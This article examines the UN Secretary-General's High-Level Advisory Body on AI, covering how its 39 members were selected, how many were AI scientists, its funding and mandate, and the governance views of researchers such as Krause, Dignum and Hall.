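# Scientists on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI

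## The advisory body and its place in the United Nations

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), appointed the 39 members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to advise on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The body worked for about a year and published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The final report's seven recommendations included an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up both, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue).

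The members of the Advisory Body came from governments, companies, civil society and universities. A minority were AI scientists, meaning members who held a university or public research post in AI, computing or a close technical field when they joined. All 39 members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. They could therefore say what they liked, but nothing they wrote was binding on any state.

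### Who can decide what

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, the Secretariat. He can convene advisers on any subject, publish their reports and propose items for the General Assembly's agenda. He has little power over the Assembly. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook for delegates, he cannot convene a formal Assembly meeting, the only kind in which the Assembly takes decisions. When the Assembly "takes note of" a report, it acknowledges receipt without approving or disapproving of the report.

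Creating an institution in the name of the member states requires a resolution. The General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council are the three UN organs that currently adopt resolutions, according to the UN guide *Drafting Resolutions*. The Assembly is the only one of the three in which all 193 member states have a seat, and governments took up the proposals on AI there.

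Guterres chose the members of the Advisory Body himself and could extend its term on his own authority. His role in choosing the Panel is narrower. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, he runs an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body's final report, discusses whether the world might one day need an AI agency with enforcement powers, and acknowledges that any decision to begin a formal process "would, naturally, lie with Member States".

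### From the 2020 Roadmap to the launch

The plan for an AI advisory body predates ChatGPT. In July 2018 Guterres convened a 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. The panel reported in June 2019, and Guterres responded in June 2020 with a *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (UN, 2020). In it he wrote that he intended to establish "a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation".

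His three reasons were that developing countries were largely absent from the main forums on AI, that more than 160 sets of AI principles existed without a common platform, and that public administrations lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. The first two concerns, representation and coordination, became headings in the Advisory Body's final report four years later. The Roadmap also said the future body could serve as a forum for sharing best practices and exchanging views on AI standards, work that its members proposed in 2024 to give to separate institutions. Part of the final report's framework was thus circulating among UN officials before the Advisory Body had any members. However, the Roadmap's AI passages do not mention a panel of scientists to assess the evidence.

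In 2020 Guterres also wanted the body to comprise member states, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. By 2023 the plan had changed to a group of individual experts, in which a university researcher had the same standing as a minister.

The Advisory Body was formed three years after the Roadmap. The Roadmap had also announced an Envoy on Technology, whose office took on setting up the body, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In May 2023 Guterres issued a UN policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), which proposed that states agree on common principles for digital technology, including the governance of AI. A public call for members of the Advisory Body closed on 31 August 2023, and a call for short papers on global AI governance, intended as background for the first meeting, closed a month later.

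### Mandate, money and secretariat

Guterres launched the body on 26 October 2023 at a press conference in New York. He said it would work independently and asked it for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year in three areas: the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways of using it for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The recommendations would feed into the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), according to his remarks in the UN's *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*.

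Under its one-page terms of reference, annexed to its final report, the Advisory Body was to provide analysis and recommendations on the international governance of AI in two reports. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to present options. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could provide detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI. The body had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

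The only new institution that the terms of reference name is an agency. The members declined to recommend one for the time being, but they did recommend a scientific panel, which their mandate did not mention. On this point at least, they went beyond what officials had set out for them, although the idea of a panel may not have been their own. From the start, in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, they interpreted their task broadly, to include preparing institutions for faster change as well as governing the AI of the day.

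The members' term was one year, which left little time for either report. According to the UN, they produced the interim report in under two months, spent five months on consultations, and wrote the final report in under three months.

The advisory body's terms of reference required funding from "extrabudgetary donor resources", meaning voluntary gifts, and it received no money from the UN's regular budget, to which all member states contribute. The final report lists 14 donors that made financial or in-kind contributions: eleven governments (the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom), the European Union, the International Organisation of La Francophonie and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. The list doesn't give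 amounts, and a donor's inclusion is not evidence that it influenced the text.

One early budget, for $357,581, survives in the UN's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a trust-fund document from November. Up to $264,263, nearly three quarters of the total, was for bringing the members to New York for a meeting on 7 and 8 December. Up to $63,317 was for help with drafting the interim report, including one or more consultants to conduct research and "aid drafting".

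The secretariat was in the Technology Envoy's office, under Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat and one of the body's 39 members. According to the same document, the secretariat's work included preparing meetings and minutes, doing research, drafting reports and conducting public advocacy. The office had to clear all communications about the body's work unless the partners agreed otherwise in writing. It also had to maintain "a strong connection to the Global Digital Compact process", in which it had its own role.

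This arrangement makes influence harder to trace. Where the Advisory Body's reports and the Compact resemble each other, the advisers may have persuaded governments. But the same officials were close to both texts and could have carried ideas in either direction.

### How governments negotiate a UN text

Large negotiations in the Assembly usually begin when its President asks two ambassadors to act as co-facilitators. They consult the other delegations and write a zero draft, the first full text that governments see. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, advises diplomats to build a zero draft from "agreed language", wording that states have already accepted elsewhere, and to explain the reasons for anything new. An expert report does not count as agreed language, so a sentence from the Compact was easier to get into the Resolution than one from *Governing AI for Humanity*.

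Delegations then go through the draft paragraph by paragraph in informal meetings. They propose additions and deletions, and put square brackets around words they cannot agree on. Between rounds, the co-facilitators circulate new versions labelled rev1, rev2 and so on. Agreement on a single paragraph is provisional, because many delegations will not commit until they have seen the whole text.

The opening paragraph of the 2025 Resolution became more restrictive over three drafts posted on the UN (2025) website. In rev2, posted in June, the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact. In rev3, dated 24 June, the co-facilitators applied them to the new resolution, which now did "not touch" the military development or use of AI. Rev4, dated 17 July, extended the restriction to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted it in nearly that form. Successive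 drafts show when and how a text changed, but they seldom reveal which government asked for the change.

When the informal talks end, a sponsor submits the text and the Assembly acts on it in a formal meeting. The Assembly usually adopts the text by consensus, which means that no state calls for a vote. The *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2026), from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, reports that most resolutions since 1975 have passed this way and puts the share in one recent session at 72 per cent. If the Assembly does vote, a simple majority is enough for most subjects, but some "important questions" need two thirds, according to *Action Phase*, the UN's guide to Assembly decisions.

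The UN General Assembly adopted the Resolution without a vote, according to its record of the decision. A single delegation cannot permanently block a resolution, because the sponsor can still ask for a vote. But co-facilitators who want consensus have a strong reason to soften wording that a determined minority dislikes. According to the UN's own drafting guide, compromise sometimes leaves the final wording unclear.

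### The sequence of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Guterres announces an AI advisory body in the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation |
| May 2023 | Guterres publishes his policy brief on a Global Digital Compact |
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres launches the Advisory Body |
| 21 December 2023 | The Advisory Body publishes its interim report |
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report |
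| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Compact, which commits it to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which establishes the Panel and the Dialogue |

The final report came out only three days before states adopted the Compact, which governments had been negotiating since the spring of 2024, so it can hardly have been the source of the Compact's wording. If the advisers influenced the Compact, they did so earlier, through the interim report or through their contacts with governments, which included a presentation to member states on 12 January 2024 and updates on 25 March and 22 April. *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, states that the final report's recommendations "provided inspiration" for the states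 that adopted the Compact. Given the dates, that can be true only of recommendations that governments already knew in some earlier form.

### Three questions about influence

To say that scientists influenced the outcome could mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

If a government, a UN official or an outside researcher published the idea of an international scientific panel on AI before October 2023, the Advisory Body's scientists did not originate it. They can at most have adopted it and added their authority to it. If the earlier proposal came from scientists outside the body, scientists would still have influenced the proposal, but not through the Advisory Body.

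To show that scientists on the advisory body shaped the design of the scientific panel, evidence must connect named researchers with particular features, such as the panel's size, its independence from governments, or whether it can recommend policies or only summarise research. That evidence can come from what the researchers published, what they said in public and what is known of the drafting. A passage in the report does not show who wrote it, because 39 people signed the report and a secretariat and consultants helped draft it.

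Whether that design survived in the text that governments adopted is the easiest of the three questions to check, because the documents are public. The comparison has to cover the details of what was proposed and adopted, not just the names. For example, the Advisory Body recommended a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year, but the Assembly created one that meets annually, for up to two days.

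## How the 39 members were chosen and how many were scientists

The UN opened a public call for members in August 2023. Officials announced it by email on 9 August, according to the message Moreira forwarded in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body* (2023), and it closed on 31 August. Anyone could nominate an expert, and candidates could nominate themselves. Governments received a separate call.

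The UN asked for candidates with "leading, relevant expertise" in any field relevant to AI governance or any area where people apply AI, according to its web page for the call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Current and former government experts could apply, as could people from industry, civil society and universities. Candidates did not need a technical degree or published research, so a data-protection lawyer or a hospital manager who used AI could apply on the same terms as a machine-learning researcher.

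Most of the UN's stated criteria applied to the group as a whole, which was to be geographically representative, balanced by gender and age, and interdisciplinary. A candidate's chances therefore depended partly on who else was under consideration. The only criteria for individuals were "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute", and the UN did not explain how it would judge suitability.

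Civil society groups objected to this before the UN had named anyone. In an open letter to Gill (Global Partners Digital, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), 28 organisations wrote that three weeks was too short for them to agree on joint candidates. They asked the UN to extend the deadline by about six weeks, share the assessment criteria, guarantee seats for civil society (the call said only that such experts "may" be included) and publish the nominations afterwards. The UN gave civil society seats, but it did not extend the deadline or publish the nominations.

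### From nominations to a list of names

In September 2023, TIME reported that the call to governments came with terms of reference, which the magazine had seen, for a body of up to 32 people. Gill told TIME that his office would draw up a shortlist with input from other UN organisations, and that Guterres would pick the members from it. The body's final terms of reference also left the choice to Guterres.

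*What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023) reports a different account from a senior UN official, who told reporters the day before the launch that the Technology Envoy's office had selected the group with input from organisations such as UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Both accounts could be true if Gill's office largely settled the list and Guterres then approved it. The office also went on to run the secretariat. Neither account mentions a review by outside scientists.

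The body also grew from a planned maximum of 32 experts to the 39 people Guterres appointed. The UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from before the launch, still gives the lower figure, and the Mozilla Foundation (2023) repeated it on launch day when it announced the appointment of its adviser Abeba Birhane. The terms of reference in the final report provide for 38 members and a "member Secretary", so they were revised after TIME saw the earlier version. The UN has not explained why it added seats or who received them.

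### How many people applied

Published totals for the nominations range from 1,600 to more than 2,000:

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gill, speaking to TIME on 30 August 2023 | More than 1,600 | Public call, one day before it closed |
| Gill, in the same interview | More than 2,000 | His forecast once government nominations were added |
| Mozilla Foundation, October 2023 | 1,800, from more than 100 countries | Not stated |
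| Access Partnership | Over 1,800, from 128 countries | Not stated |
| UN, on its page about the body | Over 2,000 | Not stated |

The figure of 128 countries comes from *Access Alert*, a summary of the interim report by the consultancy Access Partnership. The most likely explanation for the different totals is that the public call had drawn about 1,800 names by the time it closed, and government nominations took the total past 2,000. This fits Gill's forecast, but no source confirms it. Alternatively, there may have been 1,800 people and 2,000 nominations, since several organisations could nominate the same person.

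The acceptance rate is about 2 per cent on either total, since 39 is 1.95 per cent of 2,000 and 2.2 per cent of 1,800. The totals are minimums, so both rates are slight overestimates. Leaving out Gill, whose seat as secretary probably came with his job, lowers the first figure to 1.9 per cent.

A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of scientific quality, because nominating oneself took little effort and many of the 2,000 candidates may have had no realistic chance. The rate could also have differed greatly between the two routes. The real split is unknown, but if governments had put forward 400 people and the public call 1,600, and each route had filled 19 seats, a government's candidate would have had a chance of nearly 5 per cent and a candidate from the public call just over 1 per cent.

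The UN published the members' names and posts, but not the list of nominees, the shortlist, any scores or reasons, or how each member came to be considered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether prominent AI researchers applied and were rejected, declined an invitation or never applied. The small number of AI scientists on the body could equally be due to officials' preferences or to who put their names forward.

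### Classifying the members

The table below starts from the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the official list of 26 October 2023, and sorts the members by these rules:

- Only the post at the time of appointment counts. Carme Artigas is an official, although her term in the Spanish government ended on 28 December 2023, according to UN News' *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*.
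- People with a university or public research post in the field count as AI scientists even if they also held another office.
- People who did or advised on AI research for a company or foundation, without running it, form a separate group.
- Other members with university or research-institute posts are academics in law, philosophy or social science, a group that here includes policy specialists.
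- Officials worked for a government, a court or the UN. Executives held senior management posts in companies or large service providers.
- The last group takes in campaigners, lawyers, founders and heads of non-profit organisations, and one independent writer and researcher.

| Group | Member | Post when appointed | Country on the UN list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists (9) | Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Assistant professor of computer science, King Saud University; member of the Shura Council | Saudi Arabia |
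| | Virginia Dignum | Professor of responsible AI, Umeå University | Portugal/Netherlands |
| | Wendy Hall | Professor of computer science, University of Southampton | United Kingdom |
| | Andreas Krause | Professor, ETH Zurich | Switzerland |
| | Maria Vanina Martinez Posse | Research fellow, IIIA-CSIC, a public AI research institute | Argentina |
| | Petri Myllymäki | Professor of computer science, University of Helsinki | Finland |
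| | Seydina Moussa Ndiaye | Lecturer, Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University | Senegal |
| | Craig Ramlal | Head of the Control Systems Group, University of the West Indies | Trinidad and Tobago |
| | Yi Zeng | Professor and laboratory director, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China |
| Company and foundation researchers (2) | Abeba Birhane | Senior adviser in AI accountability, Mozilla Foundation | Ethiopia |
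| | Nazneen Rajani | Lead researcher, Hugging Face | India |
| Academics in law, philosophy and social science (7) | Anna Abramova | Director, MGIMO University AI Centre | Russia |
| | Paolo Benanti | Lecturer, Pontifical Gregorian University | Italy |
| | Arisa Ema | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Japan |
| | Alondra Nelson | Professor, Institute for Advanced Study | United States |
| | Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | Professor, University of Pretoria | South Africa |
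| | Marietje Schaake | International policy director, Stanford Cyber Policy Center | Netherlands |
| | Zhang Linghan | Professor, Institute of Data Law, China University of Political Science and Law | China |
| Officials (9) | Omar Sultan Al Olama | Minister of state for AI | United Arab Emirates |
| | Estela Aranha | Special adviser to the minister of justice | Brazil |
| | Carme Artigas | Secretary of state for digitalisation and AI | Spain |
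| | Anna Christmann | Federal aerospace coordinator | Germany |
| | Amandeep Singh Gill | UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | None given |
| | He Ruimin | Government chief AI officer | Singapore |
| | Haksoo Ko | Chairman, Personal Information Protection Commission | South Korea |
| | Philip Thigo | Government adviser | Kenya |
| | Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez | Chief of staff to a Supreme Court justice | Mexico |
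| Executives (6) | Ran Balicer | Chief innovation officer, Clalit Health Services | Israel |
| | Ian Bremmer | President, Eurasia Group | United States |
| | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft | New Zealand |
| | Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology officer, Sony | Japan |
| | James Manyika | Senior vice president, Google-Alphabet | Zimbabwe |
| | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Albania |
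| Advocates, founders and independents (6) | Nighat Dad | Executive director, Digital Rights Foundation | Pakistan |
| | Vilas Dhar | President, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | United States |
| | Mohamed Farahat | Legal consultant; vice-chair of an advisory group of the North Africa Internet Governance Forum | Egypt |
| | Rahaf Harfoush | Digital anthropologist | France |
| | Sharad Sharma | Co-founder, iSPIRT Foundation | India |
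| | Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder, Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Estonia |

Nine members were AI scientists under these rules, the same as the number of officials. Five of them, Dignum, Hall, Martinez Posse, Myllymäki and Zeng, are easy to classify because they held research posts in AI or computing and no other post on the list. Zeng was also an expert adviser to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which lists him at the Chinese Academy's Institute of Automation.

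Classifying the other four takes some judgement. Al-Abdulkarim sat in Saudi Arabia's consultative assembly, and the UN listed that post before her university one. Ramlal's field is control engineering, which deals with systems that regulate themselves through feedback and shares much of its mathematics with machine learning. The UN gave no field for Krause or Ndiaye, but Krause is a machine-learning researcher and Ndiaye is an AI specialist.

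Of the members not counted as scientists, Abramova comes closest to qualifying. Her title mentions AI, but MGIMO is a university of international relations, and the title alone does not show that she did technical research. Counting her would raise the total from nine to ten, while treating Al-Abdulkarim as a legislator would lower it from nine to eight.

A member could have technical training without holding a research post. Gill has a first degree in electronics and electrical communications, according to the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*, but his doctorate was on nuclear diplomacy and he joined India's diplomatic service in 1992. Nelson, a sociologist, knew a great deal about science policy but did not do AI research. She had been acting director of the White House science office and led the creation of its Blueprint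 for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems.

Wider definitions change the count considerably:

| Who counts as a scientist | Members | Share of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| University and public researchers whose listed post identifies AI or computing | 6 | 15% |
| All AI scientists, which adds Krause, Ndiaye and Ramlal | 9 | 23% |
| AI scientists plus Birhane and Rajani | 11 | 28% |
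| The same 11 plus Kitano, Manyika and Murati, who ran technology or research at large companies | 14 | 36% |
| Academics and researchers in every subject, without the three executives | 18 | 46% |
| Academics and researchers in every subject, with the three executives | 21 | 54% |

Scientists were a majority only if the term includes lawyers, philosophers and sociologists, as well as the technology chiefs of Sony and OpenAI and a senior Google executive. Nine members were AI scientists, which is the most useful figure for judging whether AI researchers steered the outcome, though Birhane and Rajani could reasonably be added. The final report represents a "majority consensus" of the 39 members, so even if all nine had agreed on a point, they would have needed eleven other members to reach a majority of 20.

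Henshall noted that five of the 39 members had recently appeared on TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI: Al Olama, Birhane, Manyika, Nelson and Zeng. Of these five, only Zeng was an AI scientist under the rules above.

### Region and gender

Guterres described the body at its launch as gender-balanced, geographically diverse and spanning generations. It was gender-balanced, with 20 women and 19 men, and four of the nine AI scientists were women. The claim about generations is hard to check because the official list gives no ages.

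The official list gives a nationality for every member except Gill. It includes 33 countries if both of Dignum's nationalities count, which matches the UN's own total. Of the other 38 members, 14 came from the Western European and Others Group, a UN voting group that also includes the United States, Israel and New Zealand. Eleven came from Asia and the Pacific, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe.

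This was a wider spread than in many AI forums, but it did not match the UN's membership. Countries in the UN's Western European and Others group make up 15 per cent of member states but supplied 37 per cent of these members. African countries make up 28 per cent of member states but supplied 16 per cent.

Counting members by nationality also understates the role of institutions in rich countries. Manyika counted as Zimbabwean, Murati as Albanian, Birhane as Ethiopian and Rajani as Indian, but all four worked for American organisations. Martinez Posse, from Argentina, worked at a Spanish institute. Classifying these five by employer would raise the number of Western members from 14 to 19, half of the 38. The list has three Americans, but nine members held posts at organisations headquartered in the United States.

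The AI scientists were more evenly spread. Four came from Western Europe, two from Asia, two from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from Africa. None worked at an American university, although the United States had many of the world's leading AI laboratories. The American organisations on the list were companies, foundations, a policy centre and an institute whose member was a sociologist.

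### Company members and conflicts of interest

Five members worked for companies that develop AI or host it for others: Crampton at Microsoft, Kitano at Sony, Manyika at Google, Murati at OpenAI and Rajani at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They made up 13 per cent of the body, but iTnews Asia's *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance*, a news report on the launch, named Kitano, Murati and Crampton before any other member.

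At the briefing before the launch, a reporter asked the senior UN official about possible conflicts of interest, who replied that "impartiality will come about organically" from putting various interests on the table together, according to Henshall. Neither the terms of reference nor the public call requires members to disclose their interests. Officials may have asked for declarations in private, but the public documents contain none.

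The official's answer is partly convincing when a member's interest is obvious. Everyone in the room knew that Crampton worked for Microsoft, and a digital-rights campaigner such as Dad could argue against her. But members cannot correct for interests they don't know about, such as shares in a company, consultancy fees or a corporate research grant. University scientists can have such interests too, so the lack of a disclosure rule matters for the nine as well as the executives. Opposing interests also do little to correct a bias that most members share.

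Some civil society groups later opposed company membership. In a submission about the Panel, the body's successor on scientific questions, the Global Digital Justice Forum called for strict conflict-of-interest rules and no industry-backed members, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The Forum would still allow companies to be consulted under clear terms. The case for excluding companies is stronger for a scientific assessment body like the Panel than for a group advising on policy.

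Guterres warned in his launch remarks that AI expertise was "concentrated in a handful of companies and countries", which could deepen global inequalities. That concentration is also a reason to give companies some seats, although Guterres did not make this argument. The nine AI scientists all worked at universities or public institutes, so without Murati and Manyika the Advisory Body would have had much less direct knowledge of how companies build and release the largest models.

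### Why the UN wanted a mixed body

In its launch press release, the UN (2023) argued that the body's "global, gender-balanced and interdisciplinary makeup" would help it play a unique role. Guterres wanted a conversation across disciplines and sectors so that everyone would share in the benefits of AI and governments could contain its risks. In a later account of the body, the UN listed public policy, science, technology, anthropology and human rights among the members' fields, and wrote that the mix was meant partly to bridge the views of different groups.

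This reasoning suits the terms of reference, which called for options for international governance. Computer scientists have no special authority on how to design a UN institution or apply human rights law, and nine officials could judge what governments might accept. The reasoning is less suited to another task in the same press release, "building a global scientific consensus on risks and challenges". A group with nine AI scientists, chosen partly for balance and working part of the time on law and institutions, could report on such a consensus but was poorly equipped to establish one.

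In August 2023, when the plan was still for 32 members, TIME asked Gill whether so large a body would be unwieldy and leave the secretariat with too much influence over the report. He replied that the secretariat would not seek to influence the findings. The final body had 39 members and only two months until its first deadline, which gave the people who organised the work and drafted the text considerable room to shape it. None of the four members in its leading posts, co-chairs Artigas and Manyika and co-rapporteurs Bremmer and Schaake, was an AI scientist when appointed.

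## The researchers on the body and what they argued for

None of the nine AI scientists held a leading post on the Advisory Body, so they could influence its reports only by persuading other members. Five of them have set out their views on AI and its governance in interviews, papers or press conferences since 2023: Andreas Krause, Petri Myllymäki, Wendy Hall, Virginia Dignum and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye. Most of the five wanted developing countries to have a larger role. They differed on how far to restrain the technology, how much to trust the companies that build it, and how much power to give an international institution.

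### Fields and careers

Krause works on machine learning, particularly on how a system can make reliable decisions from data when the outcome is uncertain. He chaired ETH Zurich's AI Center and had co-founded LatticeFlow, a company that works on robust and trustworthy AI, according to his Falling Walls prize juror profile, *Andreas Krause*. The UN list of members gives only his professorship. Rules that require developers to test their models could bring such a company business. If Krause still had a stake in it, a disclosure rule would have covered this kind of interest.

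Myllymäki has more than 30 years' experience in AI research and specialises in machine learning, according to the University of Helsinki's *Petri Myllymäki, Ph.D., Docent of Computer Science*. He is vice-director of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), where a central aim is to build AI that needs less data and energy. He and Krause were both fellows of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, when they joined the Advisory Body (ELLIS, 2023).

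Hall and Dignum were closer to public policy. Hall, a computer scientist, directs the University of Southampton's Web Science Institute, which studies digital technologies together with the societies that use them. Dignum studied applied mathematics in Lisbon and AI in the Netherlands, then taught and developed software in Swaziland (now Eswatini) before taking a PhD. She focuses on the ethics, governance and social impact of AI at Umeå University in Sweden.

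Dignum also has a technical view that sets her apart from much of her field. In an interview with the Carnegie Council after her service, she argued that people now equate AI with models that learn statistical patterns from data. She said that systems built on rules, plans or causal relations are also AI, and are much more transparent and easier to regulate. On this view, AI is hard to govern partly because of the methods chosen to build it. Krause and Myllymäki, who specialise in learning from data, tried to make such systems more reliable or less wasteful.

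Ndiaye, who lectured in Senegal, was the only one of the five who worked in a developing country.

The jobs of the other four AI scientists, Yi Zeng, Maria Vanina Martinez Posse, Craig Ramlal and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, show their expertise but not what they wanted from the UN. Zeng's laboratory, for example, worked on brain-inspired AI. The UN listed Al-Abdulkarim as a speaker at a press conference in August 2024, but the transcript contains no remarks by her.

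The same caution applies to several members outside the group of nine, including Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face and the scholars Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, Arisa Ema and Zhang Linghan. Abeba Birhane, the Mozilla Foundation's adviser, was also an adjunct assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin. That post, which the UN list omits, strengthens the case for counting her as an AI scientist. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony represented the body at a press encounter with Guterres in Davos, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*. Alondra Nelson, the American sociologist, has written about the body's work at more length.

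### Extreme risks and present harms

In 2023, before the UN had chosen its advisers, an open letter from scientists and industry figures called for a freeze on training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Krause opposed the freeze in *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency* (ETH News). He doubted that anyone could enforce it, given the commercial and strategic interests behind the models, and thought it would be difficult to define what to restrict without distorting competition or holding back useful applications. He also argued that under a moratorium, developers could carry on in secret, making it virtually impossible for outsiders to examine the data behind a model or its biases.

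Krause called the use of AI-generated text and images for misinformation a real risk. He was annoyed that people did not separate such risks from the idea of machines taking over the world, which he considered science fiction. Mixing the two, he said, made it difficult to have an informed discussion about the actual risks. He wanted more basic research on safer and more trustworthy AI, and interdisciplinary work on applications such as healthcare.

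Supporters of a freeze could reply that training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Krause's argument about secrecy is therefore weaker for those models than for smaller ones. The interview predates his appointment and much progress in AI, so it is evidence of the outlook he brought to the body rather than of what he argued there.

Dignum was more alarmed about the state of the technology, but she too disliked exaggeration. When she joined the body, a press release from ALLAI (2023), an Amsterdam organisation she co-founded, quoted her comparing AI to a car without brakes, driven by someone without a licence on a road with no signs. She asked for a balanced debate "without fear mongering or extreme down-playing". In her later interview with the Carnegie Council, she criticised the idea that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system at least as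 capable as people across most tasks, would solve humanity's problems. She said the term is hard to define, and that if it means something more intelligent than any individual, groups of people who work together well already fit the definition.

She argued mainly against the belief that AI is inevitable. She said that people build the technology and can choose how to build it, or whether to build it at all, and she asked when the world would benefit from slower and more purposeful development. Her position differs from that of Krause, who considered a halt unworkable and wanted research to continue in the open. However, Dignum didn't propose a freeze in the interview, and she didn't explain how governments could enforce a slower pace, which was the main issue in Krause's objection.

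Hall and Hawes (2024) made a different complaint in *Making AI work for everyone*, published that February. They argued that both sides of Britain's debate over the balance between current harms and longer-term risks were in danger of neglecting the benefits of using AI for healthcare, education and sustainable growth. Hawes was a technology policy consultant and not a member of the body.

Members also differed in tone about jobs. At the August 2024 press conference, a journalist asked about workers' fears, according to the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). The reply appears to be Ndiaye's, though the transcript does not label speakers. He expected AI to destroy some jobs but create many others, and saw it as more of an opportunity than a threat to workers. Krause had been more guarded. He expected AI to change working life permanently, and said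 it is always harder to imagine new occupations than to see which old ones might disappear.

Nelson, who is not an AI scientist, gave the widest list of risks. In an October 2025 article adapted from a talk she gave that January, she included job losses, the misuse of AI for biological weapons, financial fraud, misinformation, and harm to children from deepfakes and addictive content. Her list combines a potentially catastrophic danger with everyday ones, which are usually treated separately. She did not discuss machines escaping human control.

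Jaan Tallinn, the member whose post was most clearly connected with catastrophic risk, co-founded a research centre on threats to human existence but was not an AI scientist. Zeng advised on Bengio's report on AI safety, which shows that he engaged with the subject but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Krause, Dignum and Hall all directed attention to other issues, so their statements do not support the idea that scientists brought fears of extinction to the UN.

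### A new agency or a network of existing bodies

Hall and Hawes wrote that they hoped the body would make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, depending on the responses to the interim report and "the options that emerge". This is weak evidence that Hall, one of the body's best-known scientists, supported an agency herself, because their phrase about its "functions, form, and timelines" closely follows the terms of reference, and they wrote as "we", on behalf of the body.

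The rest of their paper suggests they favoured coordination. They wrote that the body would work through existing institutions where possible, including those of the UN, and that it was not concerned with the details of regulation. They reasoned that countries first had to agree on principles and on what functions were needed, and should only then decide which institutions to create. They thought common principles were necessary because some countries lacked the capacity to manage AI alone, and because separate national rules would prevent many benefits from reaching people on a large scale.

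Around the time of the final report, Hall told Responsible AI UK, a research programme in which she holds a post, that existing international efforts were "insufficient". She said the world badly needed a global approach but did not call for an agency.

When she was appointed, Dignum said she favoured a networked approach that would build on existing work and connect the many regional initiatives. She was still cautious in September 2024, when she told Olsson (2024), in *Umeå researcher in new UN report on AI*, that a global governance structure could be difficult to create but that it was important for countries to have a dialogue and look for common solutions.

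Five months later, in February 2025, Dignum's AI Policy Lab at Umeå asked for considerably more when the UN consulted on how to set up the Panel and the Dialogue. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a panel of 35 to 50 experts from different disciplines that could give advice without waiting for governments to request it. The panel would publish a comprehensive report every year, brief governments quickly on urgent developments, and periodically audit the frameworks meant to make AI safe.

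The most ambitious proposal was for the panel to act as an "AI Accountability Board". Independent experts would examine and resolve disputes over issues such as algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. The panel would also evaluate whether the rules from the Dialogue worked. The proposal called on governments to turn the panel's recommendations into laws, updated regulations and international treaties.

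These tasks go well beyond assessing evidence. A panel that resolves disputes needs a procedure, access to information from companies and some authority over the parties, all of which would depend on governments. Combining these roles could also damage the panel's scientific standing, because a company or state that lost a dispute would have a reason to attack the panel's annual report too. The submission did not address this tension.

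In their submission, Dignum and colleagues also called for fixed annual funding from the UN, so that the panel would not depend on fluctuating contributions from member states. They wanted the UN to publish its criteria and reasons for selecting members, and an independent ethics committee to check candidates for conflicts of interest. A quarter or half of the experts would leave every two to four years. These proposals would have avoided the Advisory Body's reliance on donations and the unexplained choice of its members, though they did not criticise the Advisory Body for either in the submission.

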